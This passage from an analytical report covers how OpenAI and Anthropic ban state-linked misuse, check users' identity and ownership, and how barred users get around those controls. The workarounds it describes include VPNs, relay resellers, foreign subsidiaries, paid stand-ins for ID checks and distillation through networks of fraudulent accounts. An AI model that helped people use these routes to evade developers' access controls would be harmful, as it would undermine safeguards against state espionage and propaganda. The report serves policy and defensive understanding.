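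OpenAI also banned the Rybar users, some of whose posts got more views. Of the six posts that OpenAI traced to one prompt, the most popular had over 150,000 views and came from an account with over 600,000 followers, while the least popular had 57 views and came from an account with 827. The gap in followers probably explains most of the gap in views.

OpenAI banned two clusters of accounts that it considers likely to be Chinese, according to its June 2026 report *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*. One cluster produced comments and images claiming that AI data centres were raising families' electricity bills. In August, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) reported that the company had closed Russian accounts that promoted the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts in Israel. The campaign reached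 relatively small audiences. Researchers said the institute had falsely listed them as affiliated, according to *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

A third Russian case, from October 2026, had a larger effect. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that Russian operators ran a fake research centre in Latin America to damage Ukraine's reputation there. The centre's local staff apparently did honest research without knowing who employed them. *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that OpenAI rated the operation Category 5 on the Breakout Scale, the highest rating for any operation OpenAI has disrupted. The scale runs from Category 1, for content that stays in one community on one platform,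 to Category 6. The same report covers an Iranian operation that placed almost 100 articles under false bylines. OpenAI banned both clusters of accounts and shared information with the authorities.

#### Anthropic's cases in 2026

Anthropic's September 2026 report covers activity it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The table lists the main cases in which Anthropic saw a government or state institution behind the activity. Anthropic usually banned the accounts and shared what it had learned with partners or authorities.

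| Operation | Who Anthropic blames | Stated confidence | Accounts or targets | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage, mainly in Ukraine and Europe | Russian hackers resembling Midnight Blizzard | No level given | More than 20 organisations targeted | Mail stolen from at least eight organisations |
| Radio propaganda in the Central African Republic | Local coordinator for a Russian influence body | No level given | One account | Daily FM broadcasts |
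| Articles and scripts for Russian state media | People working for or with those outlets | High that the outlets received the work | Four accounts | At least one item aired |
| Iranian propaganda planning | Three state propaganda bodies | No level given | Three accounts | Posts on channels aligned with the Revolutionary Guards |
| Surveillance of Iranians | Units tied to domestic security forces | High | 16 accounts | Surveillance tools in use |
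| Recruiting informants on Uyghur fighters in Syria | Contractor for Chinese state security | Low that it was a contractor, not an agency | Over 100 chat groups monitored | Recruitment attempted |
| Briefings on Chinese dissidents | Contractor for Chinese government clients | Medium that it was a contractor, not an agency | Two clusters of accounts | Daily briefings for officials |
| Campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood | Officials of the United Arab Emirates | High | One account, about 300 fake influencers | No confirmed effect on policy |

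### How sure the attributions are

Stated confidence levels are easy to misread because each applies to a particular claim. In the Syrian case, Anthropic had low confidence about whether the user was a contractor or part of Chinese state security, but less doubt that the operation served the Chinese government's aims. In the Russian media case, it had high confidence that state outlets received the work, which does not show that anyone in Moscow ordered it.

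The best evidence often comes from users who reveal who they are. Anthropic could compare what the Iranian propagandists wrote about their jobs with public information about the same people. But users also boast about their connections. A group of Russian freelancers building software for attack drones claimed funding from the Defence Ministry, among others, but Anthropic could not verify this and concluded that the group was not a state body.

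Skill used to be a clue to state backing, because few groups outside governments could run a large hacking campaign. Anthropic no longer considers it reliable, since AI lets small groups do work that once needed a team. In one of its 2026 cases, Chinese-speaking operators, probably in the city of Changsha, targeted about fifty organisations and collected material that matched state intelligence priorities. Two of the operators were undergraduates. Anthropic calls the operation espionage but names no state sponsor.

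Hackers can also work through someone else's account. Several criminals described in the 2026 report used access keys stolen from Anthropic's customers, so their activity appeared under the customers' names. A developer that checked only the account would blame the victim and cut off the victim's access.

#### Criticism of the November 2025 report

Anthropic's full report on the 2025 campaign did not explain why the company blamed China. Jacob Klein, the head of its threat intelligence team, later gave CyberScoop some reasons. He said the attackers' infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state groups, and the targets matched what China's Ministry of State Security would want. The attackers also mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and appeared to stop for a Chinese holiday. Klein added that he could not disclose everything.

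These clues vary in strength. Office hours suggest a time zone, but China shares its time zone with Singapore, the Philippines and Western Australia, and working hours don't distinguish a private firm in Shanghai from a government ministry. The holiday narrows the possibilities a little. The overlap with known groups is much stronger evidence, but outsiders can't check it because Anthropic did not publish the details.

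Security researchers objected to this secrecy. Reports on hacking usually include indicators of compromise, technical traces such as server addresses that let other organisations recognise the same attacker. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, complained that Anthropic's report had none. Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, pointed out that without them defenders could not tell whether they had been victims too. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US government's cybersecurity agency, credited Anthropic for the disclosure but wanted to know what AI had added beyond standard tools. Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* also reports doubts about how autonomous the operation was, which is a separate question from who ran it.

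Klein replied that Anthropic had given indicators to technology firms, research labs and others with which it had sharing agreements. This answers only part of the complaint, because a small chemical manufacturer without such an agreement still couldn't search its systems for the attackers. Publishing the indicators would have helped that manufacturer but wouldn't have settled the attribution, since a server address can link two attacks without showing who paid for them. Anthropic did publish indicators for several of its 2026 hacking cases, including the Russian espionage.

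Other critics questioned Anthropic's motives. The Stack, a technology news site, quotes Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accusing Anthropic of "scaring everyone with dubious studies" to get open-source models regulated out of existence. LeCun also had a stake, since Meta published open-weight models. His accusation gives no reason to think the hackers came from outside China.

A better objection is that Chinese state hackers had little reason to use Claude. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that such a group could have built its own tool, whereas an American developer was likely to notice it. She suspected that the attackers wanted to be seen. Their choice was puzzling in 2025, but later cases make it less so. The law enforcement user in OpenAI's case asked ChatGPT for help with Chinese covert operations even though colleagues were running Chinese models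 locally, and Anthropic's 2026 report includes several Chinese security bodies or their contractors. These officials seem more likely to have been careless or impatient than to have been sending Washington a message.

MITRE, an American non-profit that keeps a widely used catalogue of hacking groups and techniques, attributes the campaign to a "likely China nexus" actor. The phrase could also describe a contractor or a group that the state merely tolerates, and it fits the public evidence better than Anthropic's wording does. The attackers were probably Chinese, but the public has to rely mostly on Anthropic's word that the Chinese state sponsored them.

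OpenAI's June 2026 report warrants similar care. OpenAI depends on new data centres, so it benefits if the public associates opposition to them with Chinese propaganda. The attribution may still be correct, and OpenAI acknowledged that the debate itself was legitimate, but outside confirmation would be more useful here than in a case where the developer had nothing to gain.

### What users did after losing access

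Some banned users have regained access. The probably Russian operation in OpenAI's October 2025 report had already lost its accounts once. In May 2026 Anthropic banned a reseller platform that gave Claude to virologists and other life scientists in unsupported regions, and the operator had access again within days. That operator wasn't a hacking group, but a determined intelligence service would presumably do at least as well. Anthropic also banned 29 Claude accounts that one man in Bangladesh had rotated through to produce fake news for an opposition party, and it expects new ones to appear.

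Some users had alternatives before any ban. The operators behind OpenAI's two Chinese cases of February 2025 had also used, or tried to use, another American lab's models. The Takaichi campaign went ahead after ChatGPT refused to help. The evidence for this is unusually direct because the user came back and described the campaign. The user's reports mentioned locally run copies of DeepSeek and Qwen, two Chinese open-weight models, though OpenAI did not establish which model, if any, replaced ChatGPT. These cases don't show how often a ban leads users to switch to another model.

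Evidence that a closure ended an operation for good is hard to find. Anthropic writes that it banned every account it could link to four weapons projects, and that this "shut down the whole operation" in each case. Yet it has evidence that the Yemeni group had already built a simulation toolkit that worked offline without Claude. A developer can see that a user has stopped sending requests, but not whether the user has given up or switched to a model on a private computer.

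A small audience is also weak evidence that a ban worked. The French agency's sites published at least 8,913 articles, most of which drew little visible engagement, and Anthropic says it stopped the network before it could find a real audience. Anthropic may be right, but the Takaichi campaign found almost no audience even though it ran without ChatGPT and OpenAI did not stop it. The user reported that social media platforms removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts in the first few days, which may have hurt it more than losing access to a chatbot.

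Investigating an account may do more good than closing it. If the developer warns a hacked company, the company can change its passwords and look for intruders, whatever happens to the attacker's account. If the developer shares the traces it finds, other platforms can act against parts of the operation that it can't reach, such as fake profiles and websites.

The effect of closing an account depends on whether the user still needs the model. The man in Bangladesh needed new text for every batch of stories, so each ban would interrupt his work until he opened another account. A consultant in Mali had used Claude to build the state intelligence service a surveillance platform covering about 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic's ban ended Claude's help with the design but did not affect the platform, because it was already in place and ran on local models.

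## Checking a customer's identity, residence and owners

A developer can catch a propagandist by watching what the account does, but rules about residence and ownership depend on facts that may never come up in a prompt. To apply its rules to an individual, Anthropic has to know where the person is and who employs them. For a business, it has to know where the firm is registered and run, who owns it, and whether anyone in an unsupported region can direct it. No single record establishes all of this, and the records that are easiest to collect are also the easiest to get around.

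### What each kind of evidence shows

An internet address locates only the last machine that relayed a request, which may be far from the user. The Moscow Times' Russian service (2026) describes a Russian subscriber who had paid $200 a month for over a year and connected through a virtual server in Helsinki, so the requests would have seemed to come from Finland. Anthropic closed the account anyway, which suggests that it had other evidence or distrusted the server. Developers can often recognise addresses that belong to hosting companies. But many ordinary firms route their staff's traffic through such servers, so an address of this kind is only a reason to look closer.

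Payment and contact details take almost no effort to check because the developer already has them. Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* lists the name, email address and phone number that people give when they sign up, and the payment information of those who buy something. Free accounts have no card to check. For paid accounts, the card number usually shows which country's bank issued the card, but not where the cardholder lives, since migrants keep cards from home and a man in Moscow can use his cousin's Kazakh card.

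Identity documents are much harder to fake. A passport and a matching selfie are good evidence of a person's name, age and citizenship, but Anthropic's published rule depends on where people are, and many people live outside their country of citizenship. A residence permit or local driving licence is better evidence of where someone lives, although people often keep their licences after moving away. None of these documents lists an employer, so the programmer in Berlin who works for a Moscow company could pass with a German passport, even though the rule excludes her.

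The obvious place to check a company's owners is a public register. Heron Freight's entry in the Singapore register would show that a holding company owns 60 percent of it, and a second search would show that the holding company has its headquarters in Shenzhen. But if the parent hid its stake by holding the shares through a company in the British Virgin Islands, the Singapore entry would name only that company, and the developer probably couldn't trace the ownership any further. Registers are even less reliable for identifying who controls a company, since a right to appoint directors may appear only in a private agreement between shareholders.

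The developer can also ask customers to declare who owns them. A declaration proves little by itself, because a dishonest customer can lie and an honest one may not know who is behind an investment fund that owns a fifth of its shares. It is mainly useful if it turns out to be false, because the developer can then point to the lie instead of arguing about what "control" means. Anthropic already requires its business customers to cooperate with reasonable requests for information, and its *K12 Terms* extend that duty to schools.

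### Identity checks at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic began asking some users for identity documents in April 2026. TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access certain capabilities* reports that the company linked the requests to "certain capabilities" and to routine platform integrity checks. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification* points out that the company did not specify which uses would require verification. According to Gadget Review's *Claude Users Could Be Forced to Verify With Government ID*, a privacy policy update formalised the arrangement for free and paid consumer accounts on 8 July.

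Persona Identities, an outside company, runs the checks. The user chooses the region that issued their identity document, photographs the document and may have to take a live selfie. Persona collects a template of the user's facial geometry, which counts as biometric data. According to Anthropic's help page *Identity verification on Claude*, Persona holds the images, and Anthropic staff can view them when necessary, for example to review an appeal. Anthropic also promises not to train models on them.

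Anthropic has since extended the checks to businesses. An apparently earlier version of its help page covers only individuals. In the later version, Anthropic asks an organisation for its legal name, address and registration number, along with photo identification from the person acting for it. It does not ask who owns the organisation. Heron could supply all of this without mentioning Shenzhen, although Anthropic could use the registration number to look up the owners and may ask some customers for more.

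OpenAI started checking API customers a year earlier, in April 2025, when it introduced a "Verified Organization" status that customers would need for access to some of its most advanced models. Someone acting for the organisation had to show a government-issued identity document from a country where OpenAI offered its API, and one document could verify only one organisation every 90 days. OpenAI has also checked individuals for narrower purposes, such as confirming that a ChatGPT user is an adult.

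The 2025 requirement was harder for migrants to meet than Anthropic's published rule. A Russian in Auckland whose only document was a Russian passport could not have met it, because Russia was not a supported country, though she could have found this out before uploading anything. The requirement was no better at identifying a firm's owners, since a Chinese-owned firm in Singapore could have a Singaporean manager show his identity card.

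### The complaints of October and November 2026

Many of the Russians who lost access to Claude in early October seem to have been in Russia, where Anthropic does not offer it. One of them, Roman Maresov, head of e-commerce at the Russian technology company Yandex, published the notice he received. Users in Hong Kong who connected through VPNs also reported losing access. The Moscow Times, citing the Russian outlet Baza, reported that Anthropic had closed several hundred Russian accounts in May. A Russian AI consultant guessed that users' constantly changing internet addresses had triggered Anthropic's detection systems. These closures fit the published rule, though they may have been painful for people who lost their work.

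The complaints from later in October are harder to reconcile with it. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) describes a Russian citizen living on a four-year visa in New Zealand, a supported country. He used Claude for work and personal projects. He says that Anthropic charged him for his subscription and, two days later, blocked his account immediately after he uploaded his passport. Russians in Georgia and Armenia told similar stories.

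Identity checks have had mixed results for Chinese passport holders. EconoTimes reports that one subscriber lost access to Claude after a review had accepted a Chinese passport. Another passed a check on 31 October but lost the account after a second review on 12 November. Others kept using Claude after showing Chinese passports.

All of these reports come from users, and nobody outside Anthropic has confirmed why it closed any of their accounts. Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) found no independently verified evidence that nationality alone caused the closures. People who pass a check have little reason to post about it, so the complaints can't show how often passport holders of any country fail. Anthropic had not commented on the complaints when Meduza and Tech Times UK covered them at the end of October, and EconoTimes' 13 November report contains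 no explanation from the company either.

Anthropic's published policy contains no nationality test, but in June 2026 the US government imposed one by ordering the company to keep foreign nationals away from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *Anthropic told to shut down flagship AI models for foreign users* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that the order covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models worldwide and called the order disproportionate, according to *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models* (Stanciuc, 2026). It had verified only some of its users by then, so it probably had no quick way to tell Americans from everyone else.

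An unwritten ban on Russian and Chinese citizens is a poor explanation for the closures in the Chinese cases, because Anthropic approved some Chinese passports and, in at least one case, closed the account only after a second review. Something other than the passport must have mattered, unless Anthropic changed its practice in between.

The users may already have aroused suspicion. According to EconoTimes, a check can follow access from an unsupported region or unauthorised resale of Claude. If the man in New Zealand had used Claude on a visit to Russia, for example, his passport might have added to earlier evidence, though there is no sign that he did so.

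A third possibility is that Anthropic treats a passport as evidence of residence unless the user provides better evidence. Meduza reports that the closures affected Russians abroad who had no residence permit in another country. This third explanation seems the most plausible, though there is little evidence for it.

### How a fairly accurate check closes legitimate accounts

Suppose a developer has a million accounts and its rules bar 20,000 of the people behind them. It checks everyone, catching 95 percent of the barred users and wrongly failing 3 percent of the legitimate ones. These numbers are invented, but a check with such error rates would sound respectable.

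The developer closes 19,000 accounts that it should close (0.95 × 20,000) and 29,400 that it shouldn't (0.03 × 980,000). About 61 percent of the closed accounts belong to legitimate users, even though the check is not especially bad. Legitimate users outnumber barred ones 49 to 1, so closing 3 percent of their accounts produces more closures than closing 95 percent of barred users' accounts.

The developer can do better by checking only accounts that already look suspicious, for example because their internet addresses keep changing. Suppose it picks out 30,000 accounts this way and half belong to barred users.

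| | Check everyone | Check suspicious accounts, 3% error | Check suspicious accounts, 20% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts checked | 1,000,000 | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| Barred users shut out | 19,000 | 14,250 | 14,250 |
| Legitimate users shut out | 29,400 | 450 | 3,000 |
| Mistakes as a share of closures | 61% | 3% | 17% |
| Barred users missed | 1,000 | 5,750 | 5,750 |

The middle column is probably too optimistic. Legitimate users who look suspicious tend to be people who travel, use VPNs or have recently emigrated, and their documents are the most likely to mislead the developer, so the last column uses a higher error rate for them. Checking fewer people shuts out far fewer legitimate users in total, but a disproportionate share of those shut out are migrants. Anthropic checks selected users rather than everyone, so it is closer to the last two columns than to the first. Its real error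 rates are not public.

### Notice and appeal

A user in Georgia published the letter he had received from Anthropic's security team. The team wrote that automated systems had found "a large number of signals" of Usage Policy violations and that staff had reviewed them, but it did not name a violation. The regional rule is in a separate document, the Supported Regions Policy, so he can't tell from the letter whether his location was the problem. Tech Times UK notes that nobody has independently authenticated the letter.

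A user who fails an identity check can try again with a better photograph or another document, but a user whose account Anthropic has closed has to appeal. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* tells these users to log in to the closed account and fill out a form there, which goes to the Safeguards team. They can also delete the account or export their data, though Anthropic may restrict the export depending on the violation. An organisation that Anthropic has put on hold can request a review by clicking a button. The page gives no deadline for a decision and warns that replies are slower than normal.

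Appealing an account closure is hard when the company gives no reason for it. The man in New Zealand could send proof of his address, but that wouldn't help if Anthropic had closed his account for another reason. One of the other Russian users appealed unsuccessfully.

Some appeals succeed. Anthropic (2026) reports that it banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, or about one for every ten appeals. In the previous six months, it received 52,000 appeals and overturned 1,700 bans, or about three for every hundred appeals. Anthropic (2025) counted 690,000 bans in the first half of 2025, so the number of bans grew more than sixteenfold in a year.

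These totals cover every kind of violation, so they give little information about passports. The one-in-ten figure also doesn't measure the share of bans that were mistaken. Spammers rarely appeal, which would make the true share lower, but some legitimate users give up or lose their appeals, which would make it higher. The figures do show that Anthropic reversed tens of thousands of its decisions in six months.

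### The burden on individuals

Anthropic defended its ownership rule by describing what governments can force companies to do. That argument doesn't cover an individual such as a Russian programmer in Auckland, who may have left Russia because he opposes its government. If he loses his account because of his passport, a rule aimed at states punishes him for where he was born. Even users who pass the identity check have to give a private company their passport and a face scan. Recent emigrants and refugees have the most trouble, because a passport from home may be their only document.

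The reply is that the location rule always applied to individuals, and a developer that never checks identities can't enforce it against people who use a VPN, as the Iranian propagandists did. State operatives hide who they work for when they register, so any check that might find them will also inconvenience ordinary people. Losing access to a chatbot is also much less harmful than losing a bank account or a visa, and other companies sell similar products.

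This is a good argument for checking people, but a poor one for closing an account because of a passport. If the rule depends on where someone lives, the developer can ask for a residence permit, a lease or a local tax letter before it decides. Forgers can fake these too, and reviewing them takes staff time. But the developer would at least be checking the fact its rule depends on, and the man in New Zealand would know what he had to prove.

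## How barred firms still reach the models

Identity and ownership checks catch a barred company only if it has to undergo them in its own name. It can instead buy through a subsidiary or a cloud provider, let its staff subscribe as individuals, or pay a reseller that already has accounts. In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that large Chinese companies were getting access to Claude in several of these ways, ten months after Anthropic banned companies under Chinese control.

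### The Financial Times findings on Ant and ByteDance

The most direct case is Ant Group, the Chinese payments company also known as Ant Financial. OODA Loop's *Anthropic moves to close loopholes that allow Chinese access to Claude* reports, citing people familiar with the matter, that Ant had given employees corporate Claude accounts. Employees reached the accounts through the company's intranet, which is connected to its Singapore entity. Anthropic wrote its ownership rule to stop arrangements like this. If the accounts were in the Singapore entity's name, searching a public register might have been enough to identify its parent.

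ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, was less directly involved. Five employees said that it did not facilitate access to Claude, but that in 2026 it began reimbursing engineers for personal subscriptions. The engineers connect through VPNs, so to Anthropic they look like private subscribers in other countries. The expense claims that link their subscriptions to ByteDance stay in the company's files.

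Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban* says that other Chinese companies used foreign subsidiaries to buy Claude through Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. These workarounds reportedly broke Anthropic's terms but not American or Chinese law. The article includes no reply from Ant or ByteDance. It also gives no figures for how many employees used Claude or how much, so it shows that these routes worked for some large firms but not how heavily the firms relied on them.

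Anthropic answered that it bans accounts that break the policy and keeps improving its detection. It also called itself "the only frontier AI company that restricts sales" to companies controlled by the People's Republic of China, according to The News International's *Anthropic closes loopholes allowing Chinese access to Claude AI* (2026). A second Financial Times investigation, about a week later, supports that claim for OpenAI and Google. Both confirmed that they supply Singapore-registered subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, according to The Next Web's *The Singapore side door*. OpenAI told the Financial Times, "We don't think nationality alone should decide access." Neither company's rules forbid these sales, so they are not evasion.

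Anthropic's countermeasures include checking the time zone set on a user's computer, rejecting payments from Chinese banks and pursuing services that relay requests from China. The time zone can help identify an engineer in Beijing whose traffic seems to come from Frankfurt, but it doesn't help with Ant's arrangement because Singapore and Beijing keep the same time.

Anthropic caused a row by hiding code in its programming tool, Claude Code, that could flag users who were in China or linked to a Chinese lab, according to The Decoder's *Claude Code's complicated China problem*. Thariq Shihipar of Anthropic called it a March experiment against account abuse. Alibaba then banned its employees from using Claude Code, which Anthropic's rules already barred them from doing, and told them to delete all Claude models.

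### What cloud providers know about their customers

A company that uses Claude through Azure has its account with Microsoft, so Microsoft holds the billing records and the company's registered name. Anthropic's terms still apply, but Microsoft is better placed to see who is buying. Amazon and Google are in the same position when they sell Claude on their platforms.

It is unclear whether any of the three asks who owns a customer before giving it access to Claude. Anthropic says that it works with partners to identify and ban accounts, but doesn't say which partners or what they check. The Azure cases suggest that a barred firm's subsidiary could at least sometimes get access.

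Part of the difficulty may be that a provider sells several developers' models under different rules. Microsoft supplies OpenAI's models through Azure to ByteDance, Ant, Tencent and Meituan, according to Digital Today, which was relaying a report by the cryptocurrency outlet Cryptopolitan. If the report is right, Microsoft knowingly serves these groups and would have to refuse them some models while selling them others. It could do so easily if it kept a list of barred groups and their subsidiaries, but subsidiaries that nobody recognises would be hard to add.

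### Resellers and the customers behind them

The developer may never learn that the end customer exists if that customer buys access through a reseller. A relay service gives each customer a key to the service's own server, then forwards all their requests to the developer under the service's key. Huxiu's *OpenAI“招安”孙宇晨* (2026), an article on the Chinese market for such services, explains that the developer therefore sees a single caller.

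Suppose a relay in Singapore has 5,000 customers, and 40 of them are subsidiaries of barred Chinese companies. Heron Freight, the shipping software firm from earlier, could be one of the 40. The developer sees only one account, one payment record and one stream of mixed requests about customs forms, homework and software bugs. It could check the relay's ownership perfectly and still learn nothing about Heron. If it becomes suspicious, it can only revoke the relay's key, which would also cut off the other 4,960 customers, who may have done nothing wrong.

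In China people call these relays "transfer stations". Some buy access from the developer or a cloud provider at the normal price. Others use pools of accounts that include stolen accounts and shared subscriptions, which breaks the developer's rules even if none of the relay's customers are barred. Huxiu puts the cost of this kind of access at 5 to 30 percent of the official price.

The relay market is large, but its size is weak evidence of how many barred customers use it. One relay, b.ai, which the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Justin Sun launched in May 2026, had passed two million users by early July and handled up to 18.7 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day. But b.ai gives new users free credit and sells Chinese models alongside Claude and GPT, so many of those two million may never have used an American model. Customers log in with a blockchain account and can pay anonymously,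 so even b.ai may not know who they are.

Some relay customers don't get the model they pay for. Huxiu cites an academic audit in which relays scored up to 47 percent lower than the official service, and almost 46 percent of tests meant to confirm a model's identity failed. Researchers in another study tested 28 paid relays and 400 free ones. Nine inserted malicious code into answers, 17 tried to steal cloud credentials the researchers had planted as bait, and one took cryptocurrency. A bank's security department would probably forbid its staff to use such a service, so the ban may restrict cautious companies more than reckless ones.

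### Borrowed identities in Russia

In late November, Life.ru's *В России появился теневой бизнес на подтверждении аккаунтов Claude* (2026) reported that middlemen in Russia were charging 4,000 to 5,000 roubles to get a Claude account through the identity checks of autumn 2026. The middlemen pay citizens of Tajikistan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan, often construction workers, a small sum to take the check in the account holder's place. The story comes from the Telegram channel Baza, and there is no count of the accounts verified this way.

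A photograph and a selfie can't catch this, because the passport is real and the face matches it. The check correctly identifies the worker, but someone else uses the account. Anthropic would have to notice later that the user was in Moscow, and buyers still risk losing access after paying. The workers also take a risk, because if the buyer runs a propaganda network, the only name on the account is that of a builder from Tajikistan.

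### The distillation disputes

Most figures on barred firms' access come from accusations of distillation. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI labs of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). Four months later, Freifeld reported that Anthropic had written to two American senators with a larger accusation, against operators affiliated with Alibaba and its AI lab, Qwen, covering 22 April to 5 June (*Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, 2026).

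| Accused | Exchanges with Claude | Accounts | Reported basis for naming the lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | No separate figure | Request data traced to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Hundreds | Request data matching senior staff's public profiles |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No separate figure | Request data, infrastructure, and timing that fitted its product plans |
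| Alibaba-affiliated operators | Over 28.8 million | Almost 25,000 | None in Freifeld's account of the letter |

According to Anthropic, the labs reached Claude through commercial resellers. The resellers spread traffic over large networks of accounts on Anthropic's API and on cloud platforms, and when Anthropic banned one account, they replaced it with another. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the labs' requests with those of unrelated customers. The account totals therefore reflect the resellers' operations more than the number of people at the labs who used Claude.

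Such traffic is hard to spot because it is spread over many accounts. The alleged Alibaba campaign involved 28.8 million exchanges through 25,000 accounts over 45 days, an average of about 26 per account per day. A programmer with a legitimate subscription can send more than that in a morning. The real traffic was presumably less even, since accounts closed and opened along the way, but an investigator looking at one account might still see nothing odd.

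Anthropic looks for patterns across accounts. It found the same narrow kinds of prompt arriving tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts. In DeepSeek's case, accounts also shared payment methods and synchronized their requests. Some of DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, which is valuable for teaching a model to reason. Others had Claude grade answers or rewrite politically sensitive questions into versions that a censor would accept. MiniMax was still collecting Claude's answers when Anthropic noticed it, and when Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

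#### How good the evidence is

Anthropic expressed high confidence in all three February attributions. It cited internet addresses, request data and, in some cases, other companies that had seen the same actors on their platforms. Request data that led to named researchers would be much better evidence than activity that matched working hours or a holiday. But Anthropic's post describes the evidence without reproducing it, so outsiders have to take it largely on trust, as with the 2025 hacking campaign.

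The evidence that people at DeepSeek had access to Claude is stronger than the evidence that DeepSeek trained a model on the answers. Anthropic can show access by connecting the accounts to DeepSeek, but to show training it also has to infer what happened to the answers afterwards, which it can't observe directly. A lab could use some of the same exchanges to compare Claude with its own model, although the prompts make training the more likely purpose, especially at MiniMax's volume.

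The Next Web reports that in June 2026, the month of Anthropic's letter, OpenAI suspended API access for Alibaba-linked users over suspected distillation and reported them to the American government. This gives the accusation against Alibaba some support, unless OpenAI started looking because of a tip from Anthropic.

#### What the accused said

Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters about the letter, and neither Anthropic's February post nor Freifeld's article includes a reply from DeepSeek, Moonshot or MiniMax. The Chinese government gave the fullest answer, after Michael Kratsios, a senior White House official, accused Moonshot in July of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build its new Kimi K3. SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026) quotes him as writing, "We have information that Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable".

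China's Ministry of Commerce, in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, said that such accusations "lack any actual evidence" and amount to a double standard. It argued that Chinese models come out too soon after American ones to have been copied from them, and that some already lead the world. It also said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models.

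The complaint about evidence has some merit, because the American side has published conclusions and totals but not records. The argument from timing is weaker, because MiniMax allegedly switched to a new Claude model within a day, and a lab can also learn from older versions for months before its rival's next release. The countercharge also came without evidence, and even if true, it wouldn't show that the Chinese labs were innocent.

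#### How much distillation helps a rival

The September advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), names the four companies in the table plus StepFun and Z.AI. It calls distillation the core of their AI development strategy and credits it with significantly shorter development times and lower training costs, though its summary doesn't quantify either saving. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) likewise notes that the disclosures don't measure distillation's role in China's AI sector as a whole.

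No independent estimate seems to exist of how much training on the American model's answers helps. A good one would require training the same model with and without those answers and comparing the results. Only the accused labs have what this requires, and they have no reason to publish the result.

The volume of distilled data doesn't establish how much it helped the labs' models. The agencies report billions of tokens, while a frontier model's first and longest stage of training uses trillions, so distilled answers can't be most of what the model learned from. However, the later stages, in which a model learns to reason, use tools and carry out long tasks, need far less data, and Anthropic says the labs were after those abilities. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges are less than 1 percent of the February total. They might have helped with one narrow skill, but they seem unlikely to account for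 much of a whole model.

The accusers also have something to gain. Anthropic supports controls on exporting advanced chips to China, and rapid Chinese progress makes it harder to argue that the controls work. In its February post, Anthropic argues that this progress depends "in significant part" on abilities taken from American models, which would help it defend the controls. This may be true, but the number of exchanges isn't enough to show it.

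### OpenAI's approval rule for routing services

OpenAI addresses the problem of hidden customers by vetting the middlemen. Since 20 November, its *Usage policies* (2026) have required any service that lets third parties use OpenAI's models directly to get the company's prior approval. This clearly covers a relay like b.ai. An app that only uses a model to power its own features, such as a recipe app, does not need approval for doing so. It is less clear how OpenAI would treat a chat app that adds a logo and a monthly fee and passes everything else straight through.

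Approved services must also align their enforcement with OpenAI's, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (2026). Huxiu takes this to mean that someone banned on one relay should be banned on others. To help OpenAI investigate misuse, a relay can attach a code to each request that tells end users apart. OpenAI's *Safety checks* explains that the company can then delay answers to one user or block that user without affecting anyone else on the account.

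This would solve much of the problem with the relay's 4,960 innocent customers when a ban is based on conduct, but less of it when a ban is based on place or ownership. OpenAI can use the code to tell users apart but not to identify them, so user 317 could be a student in Manila or an office in Hangzhou. The relay would have to find out, and b.ai can't because its accounts are anonymous. Huxiu concludes that b.ai will have to change its business or stop selling GPT.

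The relays that worry developers most are unlikely to apply for approval, because a service that runs on stolen accounts has nothing to gain from a review. OpenAI still has to find such a relay. Once it does, the rule means it only has to show that the relay lacked approval, not what the relay's customers did. The same policy tries to prevent indirect distillation by forbidding customers to supply OpenAI's outputs to others who train rival models. A lab that buys saved conversations from a reseller may have no contract with OpenAI, but the reseller may well have one.

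### Evidence-sharing among developers

A lab that spreads its requests over several American models may look unremarkable to each developer, so the developers have a reason to share information. Anthropic says it gives technical indicators of distillation to other AI labs, cloud providers and the authorities. A commentary from Fudan University, in Shanghai, describes a White House memorandum of 23 April 2026 that calls on companies and the government to share more information about distillation.

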